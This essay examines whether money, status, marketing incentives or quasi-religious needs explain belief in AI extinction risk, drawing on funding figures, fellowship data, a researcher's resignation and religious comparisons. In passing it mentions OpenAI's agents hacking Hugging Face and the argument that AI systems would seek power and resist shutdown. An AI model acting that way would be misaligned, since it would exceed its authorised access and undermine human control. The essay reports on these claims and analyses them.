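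Money can also make more believers visible without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 500 engineers fear AI, but funders can pay only 20 of them to work on the problem. The other 480 write ordinary software and rarely mention it. If funding rises sixfold, 120 engineers will be publishing papers and talking to journalists about the danger, though the number who are worried is still 500. In that case, the field should grow with its budget while opinion among its potential recruits stays the same.

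### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the best-known funder of work on AI risk. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. For comparison, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put its 2025 giving to all causes at a little over $1 billion.

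Some of the grants that its staff have recently approved or recommended are very large:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Alignment research at a new organisation |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical safety research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to begin with | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

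Tsimerman's belief came before the money. He had already decided to leave mathematical research when the foundation approved his grant, 12 days after first talking to him. The grant will, however, help him recruit others.

Oehlsen also encourages organisations to ask for larger budgets, partly so that they can pay higher salaries and compete for talented staff. When work on AI risk paid badly and looked eccentric, doing it was good evidence that a person believed in the danger, but that evidence weakens as pay rises.

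Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on donors who fear powerful AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. A researcher who needs grants and comes to think the danger is negligible might therefore struggle to stay in the field. But these donors don't only fund people who agree with them. Open Philanthropy gave prizes to essays that argued for less worry, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long critique of the field's insularity.

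Much of the money also depends on the success of the companies that the field criticises. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Anthropic has since listed its shares, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen suspects that much of the wealth of existing donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depends on AI.

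This gives safety organisations a financial reason to want AI companies to prosper. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, while Redwood's future funding may depend partly on OpenAI's value. This incentive could make people slower to call for a halt to AI development, but it gives them no reason to doubt that AI is powerful, since the donations depend on its power.

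Some of the money pays for media attention. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes how a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to fund reporting on AI. More coverage would let more people hear the doom argument, so money that at first only increases the number of people making the argument can later persuade others.

### Competing for a place

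The demand for training suggests that willing recruits far outnumber paid positions. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's fellowship as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. For the following winter, MATS offered fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent organisations, so a place can lead to a much better-paid job.

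Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, once put its acceptance rate at about 15%. More recently, the blogger yeedrag, who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application, estimated it at roughly 5–8% (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). Transformer also found that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. At 5–8%, a programme with 120 places would have 1,500 to 2,400 applicants.

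Kidd added that many of the applicants MATS rejects are already very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. If so, funders can enlarge the field by paying for more places, without persuading anyone new. This also fits with opinion outside the field, where the typical machine-learning researcher was no more worried in 2023 than in 2016, although AI safety had grown from a few small organisations into a profession.

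Seventy-five percent of the MATS alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. This isn't evidence that the fellowship made them more worried about AI, because most people who apply to such a programme already take the danger seriously.

MATS could test whether its fellowship changes participants' p(doom), their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that summer 2026 was the first round in which a central team reviewed applications, rather than each research group reviewing its own. Researchers could therefore compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, asking both groups for their p(doom) before the programme and a year later. The two groups should be nearly identical at the start, so any later difference would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its teaching and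 friendships as well as its money.

The best available comparison is crude. Industry researchers earn far more than academics and would lose more if governments restricted AI, yet both groups gave the same median estimate of the risk in 2023. If pay strongly biased people in one direction, their estimates should have differed. However, industry pay could bias people in both directions, by giving them a reason to think that AI will be immensely powerful and a reason to think that it will be safe.

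### Prestige and its opposite

Concern about AI brings respect in some circles and ridicule in others. It can now lead to senior positions in laboratories and government, as it did for Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the writer Jasmine Sun, who studies Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people there use "doomer" almost as a slur, picturing someone who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution.

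Sun says people in Silicon Valley gain status by building something disruptive. Her examples include the startup Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks the stigma around safety work steers impressionable young people away from it, although technical research is less affected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have warned about AI. In Washington, she said, "doomer" has been a very effective insult.

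Seeking status could therefore raise or lower a person's p(doom), depending on whom they want to impress. A very low estimate may be awkward on LessWrong, and a high one at a startup party. No study found so far isolates the effect of status on belief in AI doom. Sun's interviews describe what people admire, but they can't show whether anyone's estimate would change if people admired different things.

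In its early years, belief in AI doom brought little prestige outside a small circle, and most academics looked down on it. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke thinks believers deserve to be treated as sincere because they spelled out their fears when the idea still sounded like science fiction. His argument doesn't rule out opportunism among people who joined after 2023, when the rewards were much greater.

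Even people who care little about money or reputation may want their work to matter. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which calls for people to start new safety organisations, says there are critical problems nobody owns and adds, "You could solve one." If someone gave up another career to help save humanity, their work would lose a great deal of its meaning if they decided that humanity was never in danger.

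The wish to do important work may help explain why people in AI expect it to transform the world. It explains less well why some of them expect the result to be terrible, because a person who expects AI to cure every disease can also believe that they are doing the most important work in history.

### Does fear sell AI?

Some critics think warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Buyers may then assume it can also handle routine office work. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

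Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. Critics and salespeople can disagree about whether AI is good but agree that its power is almost unlimited. Seymour doesn't doubt that worried lab staff such as Evan Hubinger mean what they say. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx is more suspicious of the companies' motives and argues that doom stories win press coverage, impress investors and draw attention away from environmental damage.

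Transformer describes a related tactic called "safety-washing". Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, AI executives say theirs could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it before someone worse does. On this account, fear helps sell both AI in general and one company's AI over another's.

Warnings about AI's dangers may impress investors more than they do customers. The television commercials Serazio describes show AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters, which suggests that companies choose a gentler message when they pay for it. Sun finds that members of the public don't think faster emails are worth a technology that might take their jobs and kill them. Warnings also invite regulation. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the industry's own fears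 to support a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

AI companies don't seem to encourage every kind of warning. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for anything unflattering. These accounts are hard to reconcile with a general strategy of frightening people, though a company could welcome vague talk of AI's immense power and still suppress specific evidence of its own failures.

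Even if warnings raise a company's value, that alone can't explain why its staff believe them. The rise in value would explain the belief only if it helped the belief spread. For example, a company might hire more people who are worried about AI, or let them speak more freely, because investors like what they say. The public would then hear more warnings than it otherwise would, even though every speaker was sincere. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could at least check whether their price rises or falls when its researchers issue a warning.

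### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure was an unusually public test of the marketing charge. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), confirms that he announced his resignation on X on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He insisted that his colleagues' fears were not a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

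A denial proves little, since someone marketing AI would deny it too. The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked, so he would profit if warnings made AI companies look more valuable. He also became famous. But the shares were his whether or not he spoke out, and accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to promote them, so the simplest explanation is that he meant what he said. Most of the other researchers who have resigned over safety gave up less, as Mills points out, because they left after years of work and had presumably already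 received their shares.

Coxon may be unusual in his sincerity, but several people with more to lose supported him. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers still at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed his warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and could still gain from a higher share price. Yet *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which was damaging to a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

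People who exaggerate their fears for gain should sound calmer in private, but Coxon says his senior colleagues sound more afraid. Even Gary Marcus, who thinks predictions of extinction by 2030 are absurd, found this part of the story credible. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that Coxon was in a good position to report what people at the two companies commonly think, whether or not they are right.

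Rewards could still have biased the belief despite all this. A person can give up a fortune for a conviction they would never have formed with a different job and different friends.

### Why people build what they fear

Sun has asked researchers at the leading AI laboratories why they keep working on AI if they believe it could kill everyone. She spoke to each off the record for about an hour. Some were friends and others strangers, so they are not a representative sample. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. Their reasons for continuing included hope for humanity, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, and a wish to secure their own future.

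One moral justification for building powerful AI is that a careful builder should do it first, an argument that also lay behind the founding of OpenAI. Goedecke gives two further reasons why researchers find it convincing. An AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be powerful enough to save it, for instance from disease. Some researchers also expect the first superintelligence to improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. They think it could then prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.

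Whether this justifies joining a laboratory depends on how much the newcomers speed up the race. Suppose the chance of doom is 10% if a careful company wins and 30% if a careless one does, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 20%. If talented researchers join the careful company and raise its chance of winning to 55%, the risk falls to 19%. But if their work also makes everyone hurry, and this adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 21%, higher than if they had not joined.

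This argument is also convenient, because it lets people take the danger seriously and keep a very well-paid job. Self-interest may therefore distort researchers' views about what to do more than their views about how dangerous AI is. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners.

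Believing that AI development is inevitable makes it easier to stay at an AI company, since one person's resignation would hardly slow the industry. But someone who thinks leaving would change nothing still needs a reason to believe that staying will make AI safer. A safety specialist might have one if few other people could do the same job, but an engineer whom the company could replace within a month has a weaker case.

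People can also seek money because they expect AI to transform the economy. Some researchers fear that automation will create a "permanent underclass" of people whose labour is worthless, and want to become rich before that happens. If a survey found more alarm among people with valuable AI shares, readers could easily conclude that the shares had produced the alarm, even though these researchers held the belief first.

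Others are curious. One influential figure told Sun that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Another worried at a workshop that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Sun doesn't think such views are common in the laboratories. But people who hold them have no contradiction to explain, because they don't regard the loss of human control as a disaster.

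The same fear can lead people to opposite decisions. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the race was too dangerous. Around the same time, Christiano joined OpenAI, citing his fear of losing control of AI.

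## Is concern about AI doom a secular form of apocalyptic religion?

The AI risk community resembles an apocalyptic religion in some ways, but nobody has shown that religious needs or habits of thought lead people to expect AI doom. The comparison is old, and Martin Rees made it before he became concerned about AI himself. Scholars of religion have since made it in detail, and some of the community's opponents now use it as an accusation.

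A belief can resemble a religious one in its content, in the form of the group that holds it, or in what it does for the believer. A preacher who expects a plague and an epidemiologist who expects a pandemic both predict mass death, but their beliefs may be alike only in content. The comparison with religion would help explain why engineers accept the AI doom argument only if something such as a religious upbringing, a lost faith or a need for meaning made them more likely to accept it.

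### What scholars of religion noticed

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Those ideas combined alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the belief that humans would be given purified bodies to live there. Geraci found the same elements in writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped people would one day live on as minds inside machines. He argued that these writers gave an old religious hope the authority of science.

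Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, and so is Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded the best-known AI church. He closed it in 2021, then announced its return in November 2023. He said a "couple thousand people" were joining him in revering machines that might guide humanity, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends Geraci's argument to people who fear AI, since religious apocalypses usually put upheaval before paradise. This fits Yudkowsky's version of the doom argument badly, because in his version everyone dies, including the people who predicted it, and no paradise follows.

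The anthropologist Beth Singler studied an episode that is closer to traditional religion. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The threat would give people a reason to build it sooner, which would bring an earlier end to human suffering. The machine could also punish simulated copies of people who had died. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature with a deadly gaze, because hearing the argument would make a person a target. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said the post had done some readers psychological harm.

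*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2017) traces how the idea draws on older religious arguments. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent because an eternal reward outweighs any loss in this life. Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as "implicit religion", a term for religious patterns in activities that people regard as secular. Some LessWrong users noticed the likeness themselves and said they had heard the same threat in Sunday school.

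The episode shows that an argument with a religious structure could frighten people in a largely atheist community. But the Basilisk is not part of the doom argument, in which the AI does not judge anyone. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* quotes Yudkowsky's line, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." In the doom argument, the AI kills people because it can use their atoms for something else.

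### One faith with two endings

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres place AI doom within a larger movement they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of this movement. The path from the Extropians' mailing list to the founders of the leading laboratories gives that claim some support, but the link to eugenics is much more disputed.

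Torres also calls the movement a "secular religion". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they compare the singularity to the Rapture, an AI catastrophe to the final judgement, and freezing dead bodies for later revival to resurrection. On this view, people who fear AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible share a faith but disagree about the outcome. Torres speaks partly from experience. After leaving evangelical Christianity, they became a transhumanist, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", but they have since given up transhumanism too.

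Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objected to being grouped with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants faster AI development. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan accepted that the two camps have much in common, and compared their hostility to that between rival kinds of Lutherans.

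If Torres is right that both camps share one faith, that faith can't explain why one person puts the chance of doom at 90% and another puts it near zero. At most it could explain why both expect AI to transform the world. A person can also reach the worriers' conclusion without sharing their faith. Torres, a self-described "ardent apostate", for example, believes that any attempt to carry out the movement's vision will end in human extinction.

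### Becker, Duncan and the Secular Solstice

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, brought the religious comparison to a wider audience in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he said technology billionaires had found "almost a religious faith about how the world works". In his view, this faith gives them moral absolution, a sense of meaning and the promise of escaping every limit, even death. Becker traced their ideas to eugenics and to Christian beliefs about a coming golden age, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

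This claim about psychological function fits optimists better than worriers. An executive who expects AI to cure every disease can feel that almost anything done to build it is justified. Someone who expects AI to kill their children gets much less comfort from the belief, unless they also think their own company has to build it first. Becker's criticism does apply to the worriers in one respect. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of the book, describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in which, once people align AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will solve everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day.

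Becker also told Hendrix that no science supported the billionaires' claims about AI. That was easier to say in April 2025 than after a mathematician had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Farrell is also sceptical of those claims, but he is more generous to the people who believe them, whom he considers far from stupid and mostly no more hypocritical than anyone else. He recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, and so helped to create modern capitalism. He wonders whether the hope of eternal life similarly helped to create AI.

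Some critics focus on Yudkowsky's psychology. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, argues that he has confused a very human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Yudkowsky does hate death, but so do many people who don't fear AI, and a reviewer cannot check which feeling caused which belief.

The software engineer Ian Duncan offers better evidence, because he describes what people do. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) appeared eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It argues that the public can't judge warnings of AI doom without understanding the rationalist subculture behind the loudest of them. Duncan calls Yudkowsky "the prophet" and his followers "apostles", and describes a ceremony called the Secular Solstice. In December 2025 nearly 500 people, some from organisations that build or try to contain AI, gathered for it in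 a Berkeley music hall, with readings, a band and a choir of 28. The chandeliers went dark one by one as the songs moved from humanity's distant past towards its future. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

Arnold grew up between Catholicism and atheism, helps run LessWrong, and has described his role as "village priest". He invented the ceremony in 2011 for 19 friends in a New York apartment, where they sang about the first winter campfires and the technologies that would shape the future. By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% and worried that the ritual couldn't help people contemplate extinction in a healthy way. In this case, growing fear seems to have changed the ritual. Singing in the dark with 500 people who share a fear could still strengthen that fear, but Duncan doesn't compare what attendees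 believed before and after.

### Content, form and function

Critics have claimed six main parallels between the AI risk community and apocalyptic religion. Most of these parallels describe what members believe or how they behave, but don't explain why they believe it.

| Claimed parallel | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An approaching end | Content | Many people base their dates on measured progress in AI |
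| Salvation or ruin | Content | Ruin would kill believers and sceptics alike |
| A chosen few | Form and function | Believers gain no special protection |
| A founding teacher | Form | Hinton and Bengio cite AI progress as their reason, not him |
| Shared texts | Form | Members openly dispute them |
| Conversion | Form and function | People also change their minds because of evidence |

The idea of a chosen few comes closest to explaining why someone would want to believe. Brennan argues in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning contain an implicit promise that readers who learn to think better will become brilliant and happy, and will join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Brennan, who belongs to the community, thinks some newcomers want an authority to perfect their minds and then give them a part in saving the world. This desire could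 attract people to AI risk and keep them there. But it could attract them equally well to any cause that seemed important enough, so it doesn't explain why they fear AI in particular.

Yudkowsky is an odd fit for the role of founding teacher. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the community's "central figure", but complain that the community has no standard argument or single unifying text. They run Mechanize, a startup trying to automate all work, so they have a commercial reason to reject warnings of AI doom. Brennan says that Yudkowsky has kept away from efforts to organise the community, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation.

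Yudkowsky's change of mind looks like a conversion. In 1998 he declared, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He now puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, according to Konstantinou. His beliefs about superintelligence changed almost completely, but he still thought it was the most important thing in the world. A deep need for meaning could explain this, but so could a simpler account, in which he found a mistake in his reasoning about a subject he already cared about.

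### The cult charge and the Zizians

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. He had said that he feared extinction by AI and that Yudkowsky had influenced him. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Religion News Service reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and that Yudkowsky replied that "only law can prevent extinction".

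The word "cult" fits a few small groups better than the whole community. The most notorious are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) counts six violent deaths linked to the group, the last in January 2025, and reports that seven members were in jail awaiting trial. The dead include a US border agent, a California landlord, and the parents of member Michelle Zajko. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents and said she had not acted alone, according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026). Another member, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent.

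Brennan interviewed ten people connected with the Zizians and similar groups, and counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. One harmful group was Leverage Research, where a project to explain the human mind ended with some researchers taking demons literally. Another was Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, whose former members described sexual violations and pressure to take drugs. Brennan nonetheless found the wider community "remarkably functional".

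Most interviewees attributed the trouble more to beliefs than to manipulation by a leader. In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened. That idea is not part of the AI doom argument. Fear of AI contributed less directly. Ordinary work can seem pointless to people who think humanity is about to die, and those who can't get a job in AI safety may attach themselves to any project that claims to help. Small disputes can also feel as if everyone's survival depends on them.

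The same belief helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group home. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned to drive and found his first programming job, and he now gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks the harmful groups differed because they were isolated and had endless tense conversations about one another's psychology, and that groups with practical goals did better.

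Nobody has compared how often such groups form among rationalists and in other communities of young people far from home. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan's interviewees included former partners and friends, who may have been unusually frank but were not a random sample. The harmful groups also drew people who were already interested in rationalist ideas, so their history shows what some believers did with their beliefs rather than how they came to fear AI.

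### Would the same story fit climate change?

A critic could tell a similar story about climate change. Activists warn of an approaching catastrophe, honour a few prophetic figures, describe the moment they woke up to the danger and gather for marches that feel a little like services. The story fits nuclear weapons at least as well, even though the missiles were real. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, a book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci notes that America's conflict with the Soviet Union produced anxieties that appeared in popular culture, science and religion.

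A supporter of the comparison can answer that nuclear bombs have destroyed cities and thermometers record global warming, but no AI has tried to wipe out humanity. When there is less evidence, people's hopes and fears can influence their beliefs more. This is a fair point about the last steps of the doom argument, but it applies much less to the claim that AI is becoming more capable, which people can check.

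Believers also point out that they state probabilities and change them, which few people do with a creed. This reply is weaker for those who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose that new evidence is three times as likely to appear if AI is safe as if it is deadly. Someone who had put the chance of doom at 25% should lower it to 10%, but Yudkowsky should lower his estimate only from 99.5% to 98.5%. He and Soares say they can't predict how the disaster will happen, only how it will end. Barnett and colleagues call such stories "unfalsifiable", and it is hard to name an observation that would refute this one, other than a superintelligence that leaves people alive.

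Another reply is that much of the community is trying to prevent the catastrophe, whereas many religious believers welcome the end of the world or think that nothing can stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which would make no sense if they thought doom was inevitable. But religious prophecies can be conditional too, as in the Book of Jonah, where God spares Nineveh because its people repent. A clearer difference is that other people can test the remedies AI researchers propose, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, and can find out that one doesn't work.

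The religious comparison also doesn't explain why most worried researchers are worried. Nearly 500 people attended the Berkeley solstice, but about half of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 5% chance. Few of them can have belonged to anything like a congregation. A religious pattern, if it explains anything, more likely explains the very high estimates in parts of the San Francisco Bay Area than the moderate ones elsewhere.

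### How to test the comparison

Geraci analysed books, Singler studied a thought experiment and the reactions to it, and Becker and Duncan studied a subculture. None of them compared believers with similar people who don't believe. Researchers could test three versions of the religious explanation with such a comparison.

If people find AI doom persuasive because it resembles a story they learned in childhood, engineers who grew up in churches that preach a coming apocalypse should rate doom as more likely than equally knowledgeable engineers who grew up in other churches or in none. If belief in AI doom replaces a lost faith, people who have left a religion should worry more than people who kept one or never had one. And if the belief satisfies a need for meaning, people who feel that their lives lack purpose before they hear the argument should be more likely to accept it, and should worry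 less if they later find purpose elsewhere.

The existing figures are at best suggestive evidence that losing a religion contributes to concern about AI. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, about 84% held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without a religion. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% had left their family's religion. However, many programmers and scientists who have never visited LessWrong have also left a religion. The figures also don't show whether those who left are more worried about AI than those who had no religion to leave.

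No published study seems to have compared concern about AI among researchers who had left a religion and those who had never had one, although this would not be difficult. If 48% of the first group and 38% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, a survey would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had more than three times as many respondents as the two groups combined, so a few extra questions about upbringing, present faith and sense of purpose might have been enough.

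Such a survey should also ask about hopes for AI, because the TESCREAL account implies that the same background produces believers in both paradise and doom. It should ask about worries over climate change and pandemics as well. If people who have lost a faith worry more about every kind of disaster, the cause is probably a general tendency to worry or to distrust reassurance.

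## Do social explanations also fit the sceptics, and do they show who is right?

Social explanations fit the sceptics about as well as they fit the believers. They can help an outsider judge how much weight to give a capable person's acceptance or rejection of the AI doom argument, but they can't show whether the argument is sound. Forecasts are a more independent test because anyone can check them later, whoever made them. Superforecasters, the most sceptical group, have underestimated recent AI progress more than experts have, but this is only partial evidence about the risk of extinction.

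### One rule for both sides

In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed that sociologists should look for the same kinds of cause behind true and false scientific beliefs. Historians often explained true beliefs by evidence and false ones by bias. On that approach, Galileo thought the Earth moved because of what he saw through his telescope, while his opponents were defending the Church. Under Bloor's rule, sociologists would also ask what Galileo gained from his patrons and what evidence his opponents had. His opponents could point out that if the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have seemed to shift over the year, and no telescope of the time could detect such a shift.

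Bloor called this rule symmetry. A sociologist can follow it and still be sure that the Earth moves. It is meant to stop people from assuming the answer. Someone who explains fear of AI by status and religion, and scepticism by common sense, has assumed that the fear is mistaken. Believers do the same when they attribute scepticism to ignorance, as Field did based on a weak correlation.

The same kinds of social causes can influence believers and sceptics without being equally strong. The AI risk community has its own forums, funders and training programmes, while sceptics have little comparable. Many sceptics never took up the question, which needs no elaborate explanation.

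### Why many researchers dismissed the danger

David Krueger's New Scientist essay *Facing AI extinction* opens with a 2023 White House press conference at which the press secretary laughed when someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger then asks why so many AI researchers also played down the danger.

Krueger had once been unworried too. Before 2012, Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but didn't expect to live to see human-level AI and assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Krueger was deferring to others, like the newcomer who was frightened because cleverer people were, but in Krueger's case this led to calm. After ten years in the field, Krueger decided that the main reasons researchers didn't worry were cultural and historical.

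AI has a history of failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Several waves of excitement ended in disappointment, and Krueger writes that by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. Later failed predictions reminded people of this history. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them, but hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers.

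This record gave researchers good reason to distrust grand predictions. But those who had learned to distrust them would have been sceptical in 2012 whether or not neural networks were about to start working, so their scepticism was a poor guide to whether the networks would work.

The cultural part of Krueger's explanation is that when outsiders began to warn about AI, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. The danger is also hard to study, because no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system would kill everyone. A young academic who took up the subject therefore risked looking unscientific as well as eccentric.

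Krueger already took the risk seriously and was describing colleagues from memory, without a survey. Surveys of AI researchers only partly support the essay's account, since their median estimate of 5% is too high to call dismissive. Stigma may have affected what researchers said in public and chose to work on more than it affected the estimates they gave anonymously.

Outside the field, the likeness to science fiction probably matters more. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline", Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction have so little to do with people protesting against data centres, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg thinks the manner of the warnings is part of the problem. Most people who expected a 10–50% chance of extinction next year would be distraught, but safety researchers publish charts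 and careful qualifications, so listeners doubt that they mean it. Nobody doubts the sincerity of the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, but to Wennerberg they seem a little mad. A listener who reacts in these ways can dismiss both calm and frantic warnings, whether or not they are true.

People who study AI's present harms have a further reason to resist doom arguments. Someone who has spent ten years documenting biased algorithms loses attention, and perhaps funding, when news coverage shifts to extinction. Like safety researchers, these researchers also work mostly with people who share their priorities. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, researchers in AI ethics tend to think that others overstate the pace of progress, and have often dismissed human-level AI as a sci-fi story or a scam that distracts from immediate threats.

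Money can encourage scepticism too. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Trump administration officials who declared in 2025 that events had refuted the doomers, both came from technology investing. Investors in AI have an interest in avoiding strict regulation, and so does Mechanize, the startup whose founders called the doom argument unfalsifiable. As with Anthropic's staff, such an interest is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't prove that anyone is insincere.

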